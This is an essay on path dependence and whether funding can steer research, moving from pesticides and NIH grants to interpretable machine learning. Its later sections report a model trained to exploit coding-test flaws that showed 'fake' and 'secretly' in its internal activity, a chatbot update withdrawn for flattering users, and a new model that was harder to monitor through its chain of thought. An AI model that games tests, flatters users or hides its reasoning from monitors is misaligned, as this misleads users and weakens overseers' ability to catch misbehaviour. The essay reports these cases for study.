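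Cowan and Gunby's case histories, on cotton in Texas and citrus in Israel, show that growers could change how they controlled pests. In Texas, a moth whose caterpillars feed on cotton became resistant to the available insecticides in the late 1960s, and some growers could no longer protect their crop at a reasonable cost. Researchers offered them a programme for monitoring insects and fast-maturing cotton that they could harvest before the pests became too numerous. Spraying had stopped working, so farmers had much less to lose by trying something else.

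Indonesia made a similar change by government order. Heavy insecticide use on rice had killed the predators of the brown planthopper, which then destroyed large areas of the crop. In 1986 the government banned 57 insecticides for use on rice. Over the next few years it ended a large pesticide subsidy and trained farmers to manage pests in their own fields. Pesticide use fell sharply and rice harvests kept growing. But farmers were using many more pesticides again by the 2000s, after the training had declined and more products had come onto the market, and serious planthopper outbreaks returned around 2010.

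The evidence that spraying was worse is stronger here than in the other cases, because growers tried the alternatives on working farms. It is not conclusive, since integrated control takes time and skill, and the farmers who adopt it may be better managers to begin with. DDT was so effective at first that farmers would probably have adopted it even without the war. The original choice may have been reasonable given what farmers knew in 1945, and the path dependence lies mainly in how hard it was to stop spraying once insects became resistant and the damage to wildlife was clear.

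### Conditions for lasting lock-in

Nuclear power is the best evidence that an early sponsor can set a standard, and pest control the best evidence that people can keep using a method that does more harm than its rival. In both cases, the early sponsor was also a large user. The US Navy ordered and operated reactors, and armies bought DDT in bulk. They gave manufacturers an income and left behind trained people, working factories and performance records. A laboratory that publishes a promising method does not automatically get any of these.

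Comparing the alternatives was also slow and expensive. An electricity company could not build two reactors just to compare them, and a farmer needed several seasons to judge a new system of pest control. In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, by contrast, participants knew the payoffs in advance and moved to the better platform within a few rounds. Typists could also compare options more easily than the electricity company, since anyone could try another keyboard, and the evidence that they made a costly mistake is weak.

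It was hard to switch alone because much of what people had built up was useless with the alternative. France had to replace much of its reactor expertise when it changed design, and Texas growers needed different cotton plants and new advice as well as fewer chemicals. In both cases people switched when a powerful buyer decided for them or when the old method failed badly, and a modest improvement in the alternative was seldom enough.

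In both cases, users also had less reason to switch because others bore part of the harm or risk. Insecticides harmed neighbours and wildlife, and the public bore part of the risk of a reactor accident.

Machine learning meets some of these conditions better than others. A hospital can test a readable model and an opaque one on the same patient records within days, so an overlooked advantage in accuracy is easier to find than it was with reactors. However, the test cannot show how good either method would become with more work. Patients bear most of the harm from weak privacy protection, so a hospital could stay with a method that protects them badly for much the same reason that farmers kept spraying.

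## Can funding and open publication redirect a field?

Economists have tested Sandberg's view that academic research readily follows funding. Their most precise tests are in American medicine, where one agency pays for a large share of the research and keeps records of who applied for what.

### The price of moving a scientist

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, gives many of its grants to projects that scientists propose themselves. It also runs targeted competitions on narrow topics, such as childhood brain tumours, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each. The economist Kyle Myers used these competitions to test whether scientists change what they study when a funder asks them to.

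Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. This separates the effect of the money from the effect of being a better scientist. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

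Myers also estimated how much funding it takes to get scientists to change direction. An algorithm compared each competition's topic with each scientist's earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare terms that appeared in both. The less similar they were, the more the scientist would have to change to enter. From who entered which competitions and how much money each offered, Myers inferred how much funding made up for a given amount of change. To make a 30% change, which is common in his data, a scientist would have to expect about $4 million. (A one-in-five chance of winning $20 million counts as $4 million.) Since all the applicants' expected winnings add up to the prize money, a $100 million fund could move only about 25 scientists that far.

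Even a small change in research direction is expensive. According to Myers's 2018 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. In an appendix to the paper, Myers illustrates the distance with a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation further away is a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and one more is a new method of tracking genetic changes in viruses. Money also has much less influence on who applies than familiarity with the topic does. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

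These results support the sceptics, although machine learning may be easier to redirect. A piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a computer scientist who changes method mostly needs new software and skills. Doctoral students have little earlier work to abandon, so funding them may produce more change for the money than trying to convert professors. Targeted competitions may also be better value than the switching costs suggest. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, finds that these competitions seem to attract scientists who are more productive, which may more than offset the extra expense.

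The fading effect is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to establish a lasting standard. If scientists return to their old topics within five years, the standard will have to depend on something else the grants produced.

### Contracts that outlasted the war

The US government made a much larger push during the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, under Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the work behind nearly one in eight American patents. The office existed only during the war, so its contracts are a good test of whether temporary funding can have lasting effects.

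Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, looked for those effects in patents filed between 1930 and 1970. They divided the country into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and calculated the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that the office had funded. Patenting followed parallel trends in the more and less heavily funded clusters until 1940. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding. Among the funded clusters, twice the wartime share of funded patents was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970.

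The clearest case is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the office set up its main radar laboratory at MIT. Communications patents there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to their prewar level. They began rising quickly again in the 1950s, and by 1965 they were more than ten times that level.

Gross and Sampat found that during the later growth, new companies moved in or started up, inventors cited more patents from their own cluster, and the largest patent holder in each cluster came to have a smaller share of its patents. This looks like increasing returns in particular places, since each new company made the area more useful to the next. The growth did not come from the office's own contractors or from patents that cited wartime inventions. Later government money helped, but the growth did not depend on it.

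American research as a whole also shifted towards electronics and communications. After the war, patenting in the quarter of technologies that the office had funded most heavily grew over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France.

This is the best evidence here that a temporary push can have lasting effects. The office chose projects mainly for their immediate military use, so it probably was not just picking technologies that were about to boom, though nobody can rule that out. Some of the growth in funded clusters may have come at the expense of others. The office also did far more than pay for research, since it brought scientists together with manufacturers and the armed forces that would use the results, much as the Navy did with reactors. Gross and Sampat are unsure how far their findings apply to today's larger and more international research system.

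### Engineered mice and human genes

A funder can also change the terms on which researchers use each other's work, which may cost much less. In the 1990s DuPont owned or licensed patents on two methods of making genetically engineered mice, called Cre-lox and Onco, and placed strict limits on how academics could use the animals. In the late 1990s the NIH negotiated two agreements that removed most of these limits. Academics got a free licence, DuPont gave up its claims on their later discoveries, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit, distributed the mice.

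*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment. Each kind of engineered mouse has a paper that first described it, so citations to that paper roughly show who used the mouse and what for. A 2009 version of the study followed more than 2,000 of these papers. About 10% described mice that the agreements covered, and the rest, which described mice made or found in other ways, served as a comparison group. Researchers did not expect the agreements, so any change in citations relative to the comparison group was probably due to easier access.

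Citations to papers on the newly available mice rose significantly, and most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the mouse before. The mice also appeared in a wider range of journals and alongside keywords not previously linked to them. DuPont had restricted Cre-lox mice more tightly, and papers on those mice gained citations in basic research. Researchers could already get Onco mice but needed separate licences as they moved towards applications, and papers on those mice gained citations in applied research. The 2016 version also found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, although the main argument for strong patents had been that it would.

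Cheaper access to earlier work widens the range of research because a fixed cost discourages speculative projects first. Suppose a safe refinement of earlier work is worth 30 to a laboratory, and a long shot has a 5% chance of being worth 200, for an expected value of 10. If access costs 20, the laboratory pursues only the refinement. If access costs 2, both are worth trying. A patent owner could in principle charge less for long shots, but would have to know in advance what each researcher might do with the idea, which the researchers often don't know themselves.

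The sequencing of the human genome provides evidence on how long the effects of restricted access last. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* points out that new products often require several steps of invention, so rights over an early step can affect all the later ones. Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing human genes. When Celera sequenced a gene first, it held rights over the data for up to two years, until the public project sequenced the same gene and made the data freely available.

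Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimates that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20% to 30%, compared with if the genes had always been public. The effect persisted after the rights ended. Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, but the result held across a range of statistical methods. A delay of two years at most seems to have left a lasting gap, as path dependence would predict. Researchers who had already learned about a public gene had good reason to keep studying it after Celera's genes became public.

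### When openness helps the leader

The mice and genes gained because, for a time, they differed from their rivals in openness. Researchers have published most machine-learning methods, including those that compete with interpretable models, so publishing an interpretable method gives it no such advantage.

Open publication also makes adoption more self-reinforcing, so it helps a technique most if that technique is already ahead. In the worked example of Arthur's model, each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technique's value, and a lead of 20 adopters locks it in. If adopters of both techniques publish their improvements and this doubles the gain to 0.2, a lead of 10 is enough. A sponsor can then lock in a technique by paying its first ten adopters. But a sponsor who arrives when the rival technique is ten ahead is too late, whereas with a gain of 0.1, adopters who lean towards the sponsor's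 technique would still choose it.

Follow-up research can be varied and still strengthen the dominant technology. The NIH agreements widened the range of questions that people studied with DuPont's mice, but every new study also made those mice more useful to the next researcher. Freely available language models probably have a similar effect. Outsiders can inspect them, adapt them and write tools that explain them, and nearly all of that work makes the transformer more attractive and puts more interpretable designs at a greater disadvantage.

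Publication also brings the most benefit to those who can use an idea at full scale, usually companies, even when the idea came from a university group.

### Speech recognition and shared data

The statistical methods that came to dominate speech recognition began at IBM in the 1970s, funded by the company. Most researchers were then writing rules about sounds and grammar. IBM's system instead estimated how likely each sequence of words was, and how likely the recorded sound would be if someone had said those words. It then chose the sequence with the highest product of these two probabilities.

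Xiaochang Li interviewed the IBM researchers for *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* in Issues in Science and Technology. They told her that they had more computing power than anyone else and, more importantly, more text. During an antitrust case that lasted from 1969 to 1982, IBM had paid keypunch operators to enter over 100,000 pages of testimony, which gave the researchers about 100 million words to learn from, more than any university could match.

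In the competitions that Koch and Peterson describe, which began in the mid-1980s, DARPA gave research groups the same recordings and the same test. One early task used spoken questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Statistical systems, including Carnegie Mellon University's Sphinx, did well, and rule-based systems gradually dropped out. In 1992 DARPA money helped set up the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes recordings and text to researchers who could not have collected so much themselves.

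DARPA's shared data let other groups adopt an approach that had depended on one company's archive, though DARPA did not choose the winning technique. Statistical methods would probably have won eventually, since they improved as computing got cheaper, but the common test made it much easier for the field to see that these methods worked. Because the test rewarded only accuracy, the field also gave up some of its ability to explain its systems.

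A study of patents suggests that public money has influenced AI more generally in this way. In *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects*, Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021) analysed 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019. They traced the chains of later patents that built on each one, and gave high scores to patents that many lines of invention passed through. Government bodies held 929 of the patents, and 3,597 acknowledged government funding, together at most 4% of the total. The Department of Defense was the largest supporter in both groups.

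These patents had an unusually strong influence on what came later, especially those held by government bodies. The influence was greatest in the early phases and weakened as private incentives took over. Agencies may have backed areas that were promising anyway. Iori and colleagues used two methods to correct for this, but neither can remove the doubt completely. Patents also miss much of machine learning, which often appears only as papers and code. Still, the timing of their influence fits the case for early funding.

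### Keeping neural networks going

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a programme on neural networks, which most of the field then regarded as a dead end. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto led it, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The programme mainly funded meetings and collaboration among people who already believed in neural networks. It did not have to persuade anyone to change topic, so it avoided the costs that Myers measured.

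In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train a deep network one layer at a time, which revived interest in the subject. His students later used GPUs for speech recognition, and Microsoft, IBM and Google adopted the results. In 2012 he and two of his students built AlexNet, which did not use the layer-by-layer method. Most networks today do not use it either. The programme's lasting result was a group of people who knew how to make large networks work, and companies soon hired many of them.

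Neural networks would probably have come back without the programme. A Swiss group that included Jürgen Schmidhuber was also training them on GPUs and won image-recognition contests in 2011. The Canadian money may have brought the revival forward by a few years and influenced who led it. The programme is also easy to remember because it succeeded. Nobody has counted the many other unpopular ideas that funders supported and that stayed unpopular, so although this case shows that a small programme can matter, we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

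### Learning from human preferences

The closest precedent for the strategy as a whole is a training method that safety researchers developed early, published in full and saw become standard. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, described how a system could learn a goal that nobody knew how to write down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, gives each clip a score, and the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

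*e*^(first score) / (*e*^(first score) + *e*^(second score)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, imply a 73% chance that the person chooses the option with the higher score. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the person's choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

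For some years hardly any product used the method. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019, to summaries in 2020 and to following instructions in early 2022. In the 2022 project, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Even for the largest model, the extra training with human preferences took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT came out that November, and within about a year most of its competitors were using human preferences too.

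An early start and open publication cannot explain the method's spread on their own. Other researchers had published ways of learning from people's comparisons several years before 2017, but few developers had used them. The method spread when it made a product much better at very little cost, as the sceptics would predict. OpenAI would have had a strong commercial reason to find something similar anyway.

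The early work did affect the timing. When language models became good enough to be useful, there was already a method that worked, and there were people who had spent years on it. Publication then let competitors copy it quickly. Without the 2017 paper, chatbots of the same quality might have arrived a year or two later, though that is only a guess. (People who think AI is moving too fast may count the speed as a cost.)

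The method has not become locked in either. In 2023, researchers at Stanford showed how to train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, and many developers switched. For mathematics and programming, developers now often reward a system for getting the right answer, which a computer can check. Training chatbots on human preferences is still common because it is still useful.

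The property the safety researchers cared about was also partly lost in the move to products. They wanted systems to pursue what people really want, but people often choose the answer that pleases them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

### Public grants and company budgets

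Company budgets have grown a great deal since most of these examples. In *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware (2026) put the increase over the previous year at 77%. Spending of $725 billion would average about $2 billion a day across the four companies.

| Public spending | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
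| One targeted NIH competition | $3 million | about 2 minutes |
| US federal AI spending in 2021, from Brookings | $1.5 billion | 18 hours |
| US federal AI spending in 2022, from Koch and Peterson | over $6 billion | 3 days |
| All wartime research contracts, in 2022 money | over $9 billion | 4½ days |

The comparison exaggerates the difference in one respect. Capital spending goes mostly on buildings, chips and power, which the companies also use for ordinary cloud services, and very little of it pays anyone to choose between training methods. A few researchers with a good idea can still influence what those chips run, as the inventors of Mamba did. But repeating the wartime programme in AI would cost a government far more than the original did. Bush's office had a large effect partly because there was little other research funding at the time.

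The cheaper interventions look more promising at this scale. The NIH's agreements with DuPont changed the terms of access to existing mice, and DARPA's speech competitions provided data and a test that companies also found useful. Neither funder had to outspend industry. DARPA's later programme on explainable AI was a more direct attempt to fund explainability.

### What leading laboratories still publish

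All three AI examples date from a time when companies published a lot. Google described the transformer in full in 2017, and within a few years its competitors had built their businesses on it. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, architecture, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back important papers on generative AI for six months. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although some of the questions and companies had changed.

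The decline is uneven. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release the weights of strong models, often with detailed training reports, and DeepSeek's account of R1 let other groups reproduce much of the method within weeks. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, also releases its training data and code. The closed laboratories still publish a fair amount of safety research, probably because it gives away less of their commercial advantage and they want others to work on safety.

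This selective secrecy may do little to reduce publication of interpretable and privacy-preserving methods, at least while companies see them as safety work. Companies would have more reason to withhold a method that also made models cheaper or more capable, and those are the methods most likely to spread. A university group can still publish such a method and hope that a closed laboratory adopts it. The laboratory can then improve it in private, and the group may never learn that anyone used it.

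## Interpretable methods: their cost and their spread

Researchers have tried both building interpretability into models and adding tools to interpret them afterwards. An early lead could matter a great deal for the first approach, because those models have to beat rival designs, but less for the second, because engineers can add the tools to whichever design wins. Many language models now also write out their reasoning, which gives people some insight into them that almost nobody planned.

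### Simple models for data in tables

Models designed to be interpretable have their best record on data in tables, such as a patient's test results or a borrower's payment history. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when a table's columns are meaningful and well prepared, logistic regression and short lists of rules usually predict about as well as deep neural networks.

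Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. An algorithm called CORELS produced this model from Florida data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
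3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS and the short list have similar prediction error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The short list is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one typing error, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

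CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so Rudin and her colleagues proved theorems that let the algorithm discard most lists without testing them. The algorithm solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Here research reduced the computation needed to find an interpretable model, and Rudin complains that people often ignore such progress. For example, comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 partly measures how much work each method has received.

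Interpretability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data.

Much of this evidence comes from projects Rudin worked on. Arrests are also hard to predict by any method, which makes a tie more likely. Newer methods may reopen the gap. In January 2025, researchers in Germany published a new version of TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables, and reported that it beat the best tree-based methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

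### Who still uses simple models

Simple models have remained in use for many important decisions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe their earlier list of about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them. The list includes predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of the systems used regression or similar methods with a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods such as random forests were rare, and none used a transformer. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models are harder to test for every situation they may meet.

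*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), by Rudin and David Carlson, is gloomier and says that most people who use machine learning don't even try to build an interpretable model. The two claims cover different groups. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at systems that make decisions about people, many of them in government and insurance, where statisticians were using regression long before machine learning became popular. We can't tell from either claim how many of the newer systems in hospitals and banks are interpretable.

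A simple formula also doesn't help people who are not allowed to see it. According to Rudin, COMPAS's documentation indicates that the model would be interpretable if its owner published it. A sepsis warning tool from Epic, a hospital software company, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One input was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which usually means the doctor already suspects an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor use the tool to illustrate the danger of complex models, but the original version was a form of logistic regression. Epic kept the details private, so hospitals could not easily find the fault themselves.

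Rudin's explanation for the popularity of opaque models resembles an increasing-returns argument. Universities train researchers in deep learning but seldom in interpretable methods, which also have little support in standard software. Many researchers also assume that an interpretable model will be less accurate, so they don't build one and never test the assumption.

Lack of profit is another obstacle to interpretable models, because a company can license a secret formula for years but can't charge much for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests that a university or foundation pay for an interpretable model once and release it to the public. She also proposes requiring companies that sell opaque models to report how accurate an interpretable one would be. One-off funding suits tabular data because the finished model may perform as well as an opaque one and need no further subsidy.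 But courts continued to use COMPAS after the free alternative appeared, so the funder may also have to persuade people to use the new model.

### Predicting through named concepts

Images are harder than tables because a single pixel means little by itself. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a design that first turns an image into something more like a table. One part of the model, *g*, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) calls the concept encoder, scores a knee x-ray for features a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs. The other part, the classifier head *f*, receives only those scores and predicts how severe the arthritis is. The prediction for an image *x* is therefore *f*(*g*(*x*)).

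Suppose the head multiplies the score for bone spurs by 2 and adds the score for a narrowed joint. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted severity is 2.2. A doctor who sees that the supposed spur is only a shadow can change the 0.9 to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.4. An ordinary network has no such score to correct.

In the 2020 experiments, these models made about as many errors as ordinary networks. Their main drawback was the extra labour they required. As *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) points out, someone has to label the concepts in the training data as well as the right answers. With 10,000 x-rays and ten concepts, that means 100,000 extra judgements. Some newer versions use CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, to connect images with concept words. This reduces the labelling, but it makes the interpretable model depend on an opaque one.

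The concept scores may also not mean what their labels imply. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used after-the-fact tools to check which parts of an image influenced each concept, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A related problem is leakage. If engineers train both parts together, the score for bone spurs can come to carry other information that helps predict the answer, so a doctor who corrects the score also changes that other information.

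Language models can have a concept layer too. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, presented one in 2025 that classified text about as well as ordinary models. In February 2026 Guide Labs, an American start-up, released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer, designed to be interpretable. The company says the model achieves most of the capability of comparable models with less training data. The leading models are far larger, and it is unclear whether the design would remain competitive at their size.

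### Transformers with most weights at zero

Researchers can also make the transformer itself easier to interpret. Its weights are numbers that determine how strongly one internal unit affects another. In an ordinary transformer, almost none of them are zero, so each unit affects many others. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained small models in which most weights were zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

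They tested the models on 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as many units as they could, by fixing each one at its average value, without making the model much worse at the task. The units that remained are the circuit for that task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall performance. Performance on a task became much worse when they removed only its circuit, which is good evidence that they had found the right parts.

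The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, another detects which kind of mark opened it, and the model then copies that information to the end of the text. Another circuit tracks whether one list sits inside another by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Their prediction was correct, which shows more understanding of the circuit than explaining the mistakes afterwards would have. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

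*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended this to individual weights and found that people could explain a substantial share of the nonzero ones in sparse models, but not in ordinary models.

According to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Under the earlier illustrative assumption that the price of computing halves every two years, sparse models would always be about 13 to 20 years behind ordinary ones. Part of the gap arises because GPUs multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so they save little time when the zeros are scattered. Better software could narrow the gap, and larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between performance and interpretability. But Gao and colleagues think sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach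 frontier capabilities", and they have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

No realistic grant could make sparse models the standard. Gao and colleagues want to use them to study ordinary models, perhaps by building sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They also trained "bridges" that translate between the internal activity of a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. Work on built-in interpretability can therefore help people understand opaque models even if nobody adopts the readable ones.

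### Reading a finished model

Most interpretability research on large language models starts with a model that has already been trained. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

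A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate these concepts. Researchers record the activity in one layer of a language model as it processes a large amount of text. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each recording from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. In the basic version, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the features used.

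As in CORELS, λ sets the penalty for a longer explanation. People then work out what each feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most. In 2024 Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Researchers use circuit tracing to work out how a model's features affect one another on a particular prompt. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced a path from "Dallas" through a feature for Texas to the answer, "Austin". They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects as lines. In 2025 they said the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

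The graphs also leave much of a transformer's attention unexplained, and researchers need a new graph for every prompt. Gao and colleagues add that the circuits may partly reflect how the researchers divided the model's activity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 after a simpler method did better at detecting harmful requests.

Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanation in general. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know when. She was writing mainly about simple models that imitate opaque ones, and about maps showing which parts of an image a network used. In one example, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Tools that work on a model's internal activity have an advantage, because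 researchers can change that activity and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how much a small change in its activity would change the activity in the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying the layer's activity on a new prompt by these averages gives a ranked list of the words that activity tends to make the model produce, even if the model doesn't produce them on that prompt.

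Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses a "lens" to find patterns in a model's internal activity. In one test, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. According to the paper, the patterns the lens finds make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, but removing them reduced success at multi-step reasoning almost to zero. The model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions.

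The lens could also help people audit models. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in coding tests, which had led it to misbehave more widely. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" often appeared in the lens at the start of this model's responses, but almost never for a comparison model.

Each of the tool's results is a single word or word fragment, so an idea that takes two words appears in pieces. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate to each other. Results from roughly the first third of the model are mostly unreadable, and some later ones make no sense either.

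Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic invited, he predicts that the lens will be moderately useful for suggesting what to investigate, but will miss important things and raise many false alarms. He also found that it worked with only ten short prompts, so it takes much less compute than training a sparse autoencoder.

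Gurnee and colleagues used much of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous September, without retraining the model or reducing its performance. For a tool like this, the main requirement is that people have done enough research by the time a dangerous or unreliable model appears. That is closer to the argument from timing than to lock-in.

### Whether the tools entrench transformers

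The worked example of Arthur's model illustrates how much inspection tools could entrench transformers. Suppose the tools exist only for A and add 0.5 to its value for everyone. The lead needed to lock in then falls from 20 to 15 for A and rises from 20 to 25 for B. From an even start, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 62.5%.

The real effect has probably been much smaller. Researchers adopted transformers despite the loss of explainability, so ease of inspection can't have counted for much. Some of the tools may also work on other architectures. The Jacobian lens needs a series of layers and a final step that scores possible words, and most language models have both. Nanda used Qwen 3.6, whose predecessor, Qwen 3.5, is a hybrid. If Qwen 3.6 is too, his result is evidence that the lens works beyond the standard transformer. Circuit tracing would need more changes, because it treats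 attention separately.

After-the-fact explanation tools may do more to hold back interpretable models. A hospital that is satisfied with an explanation of an opaque model has less reason to pay for an interpretable one, and Rudin warned that explanation tools would prolong bad practice. This is a serious drawback with tabular data, where an interpretable model may be just as accurate. It matters less with large language models, because no interpretable model comes close to the performance of the leading ones.

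### Reasoning in words

Developers began training language models to reason at length in words because it improved the answers. People can also read this reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and more than 30 other researchers argued in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that reading it could help people notice when a model intends to misbehave. Their main reason is that on hard problems a model has to use the text as a kind of working memory, so the text is likely to contain some of the reasoning behind the answer.

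They also called this opportunity fragile, because new training methods or architectures could make the text less informative. They asked developers to measure how well people and automated monitors can use the reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out.

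Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding came largely from tests designed to make monitoring difficult, but in OpenAI's wider tests Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI says that keeping the chain of thought monitorable is still a core research goal, but that the results show the need for ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

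Forkast, a trade news site, links the decline to recurrent depth, a technique in which a model repeats some of its internal processing before it produces the next word. OpenAI's overview does not give that explanation, so the explanation needs better confirmation. If it is right, an architectural change made the model harder to monitor, which is a risk the position paper had raised.

Reasoning in words is about as widely adopted as a technique can be, yet it has become less transparent. The premise that adopting a technique secures the desired property fails here, because developers can keep the technique while its reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI knew and cared about the decline but released the model with additional monitoring. The sceptics would expect this from any company whose rivals are also improving their models.

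A funder could still make the decline in monitorability harder to ignore by paying for independent tests of each new model. The tests would cost far less than developing a competing architecture, and buyers could compare the results.

### Public money for explanation

DARPA's Explainable AI programme is the best-known example of direct funding for interpretability. It ran from 2017 to 2021, cost tens of millions of dollars and supported 11 research teams. Some teams changed neural networks to make them produce explanations, some built models that were readable from the start, and others trained simple models to imitate opaque ones.

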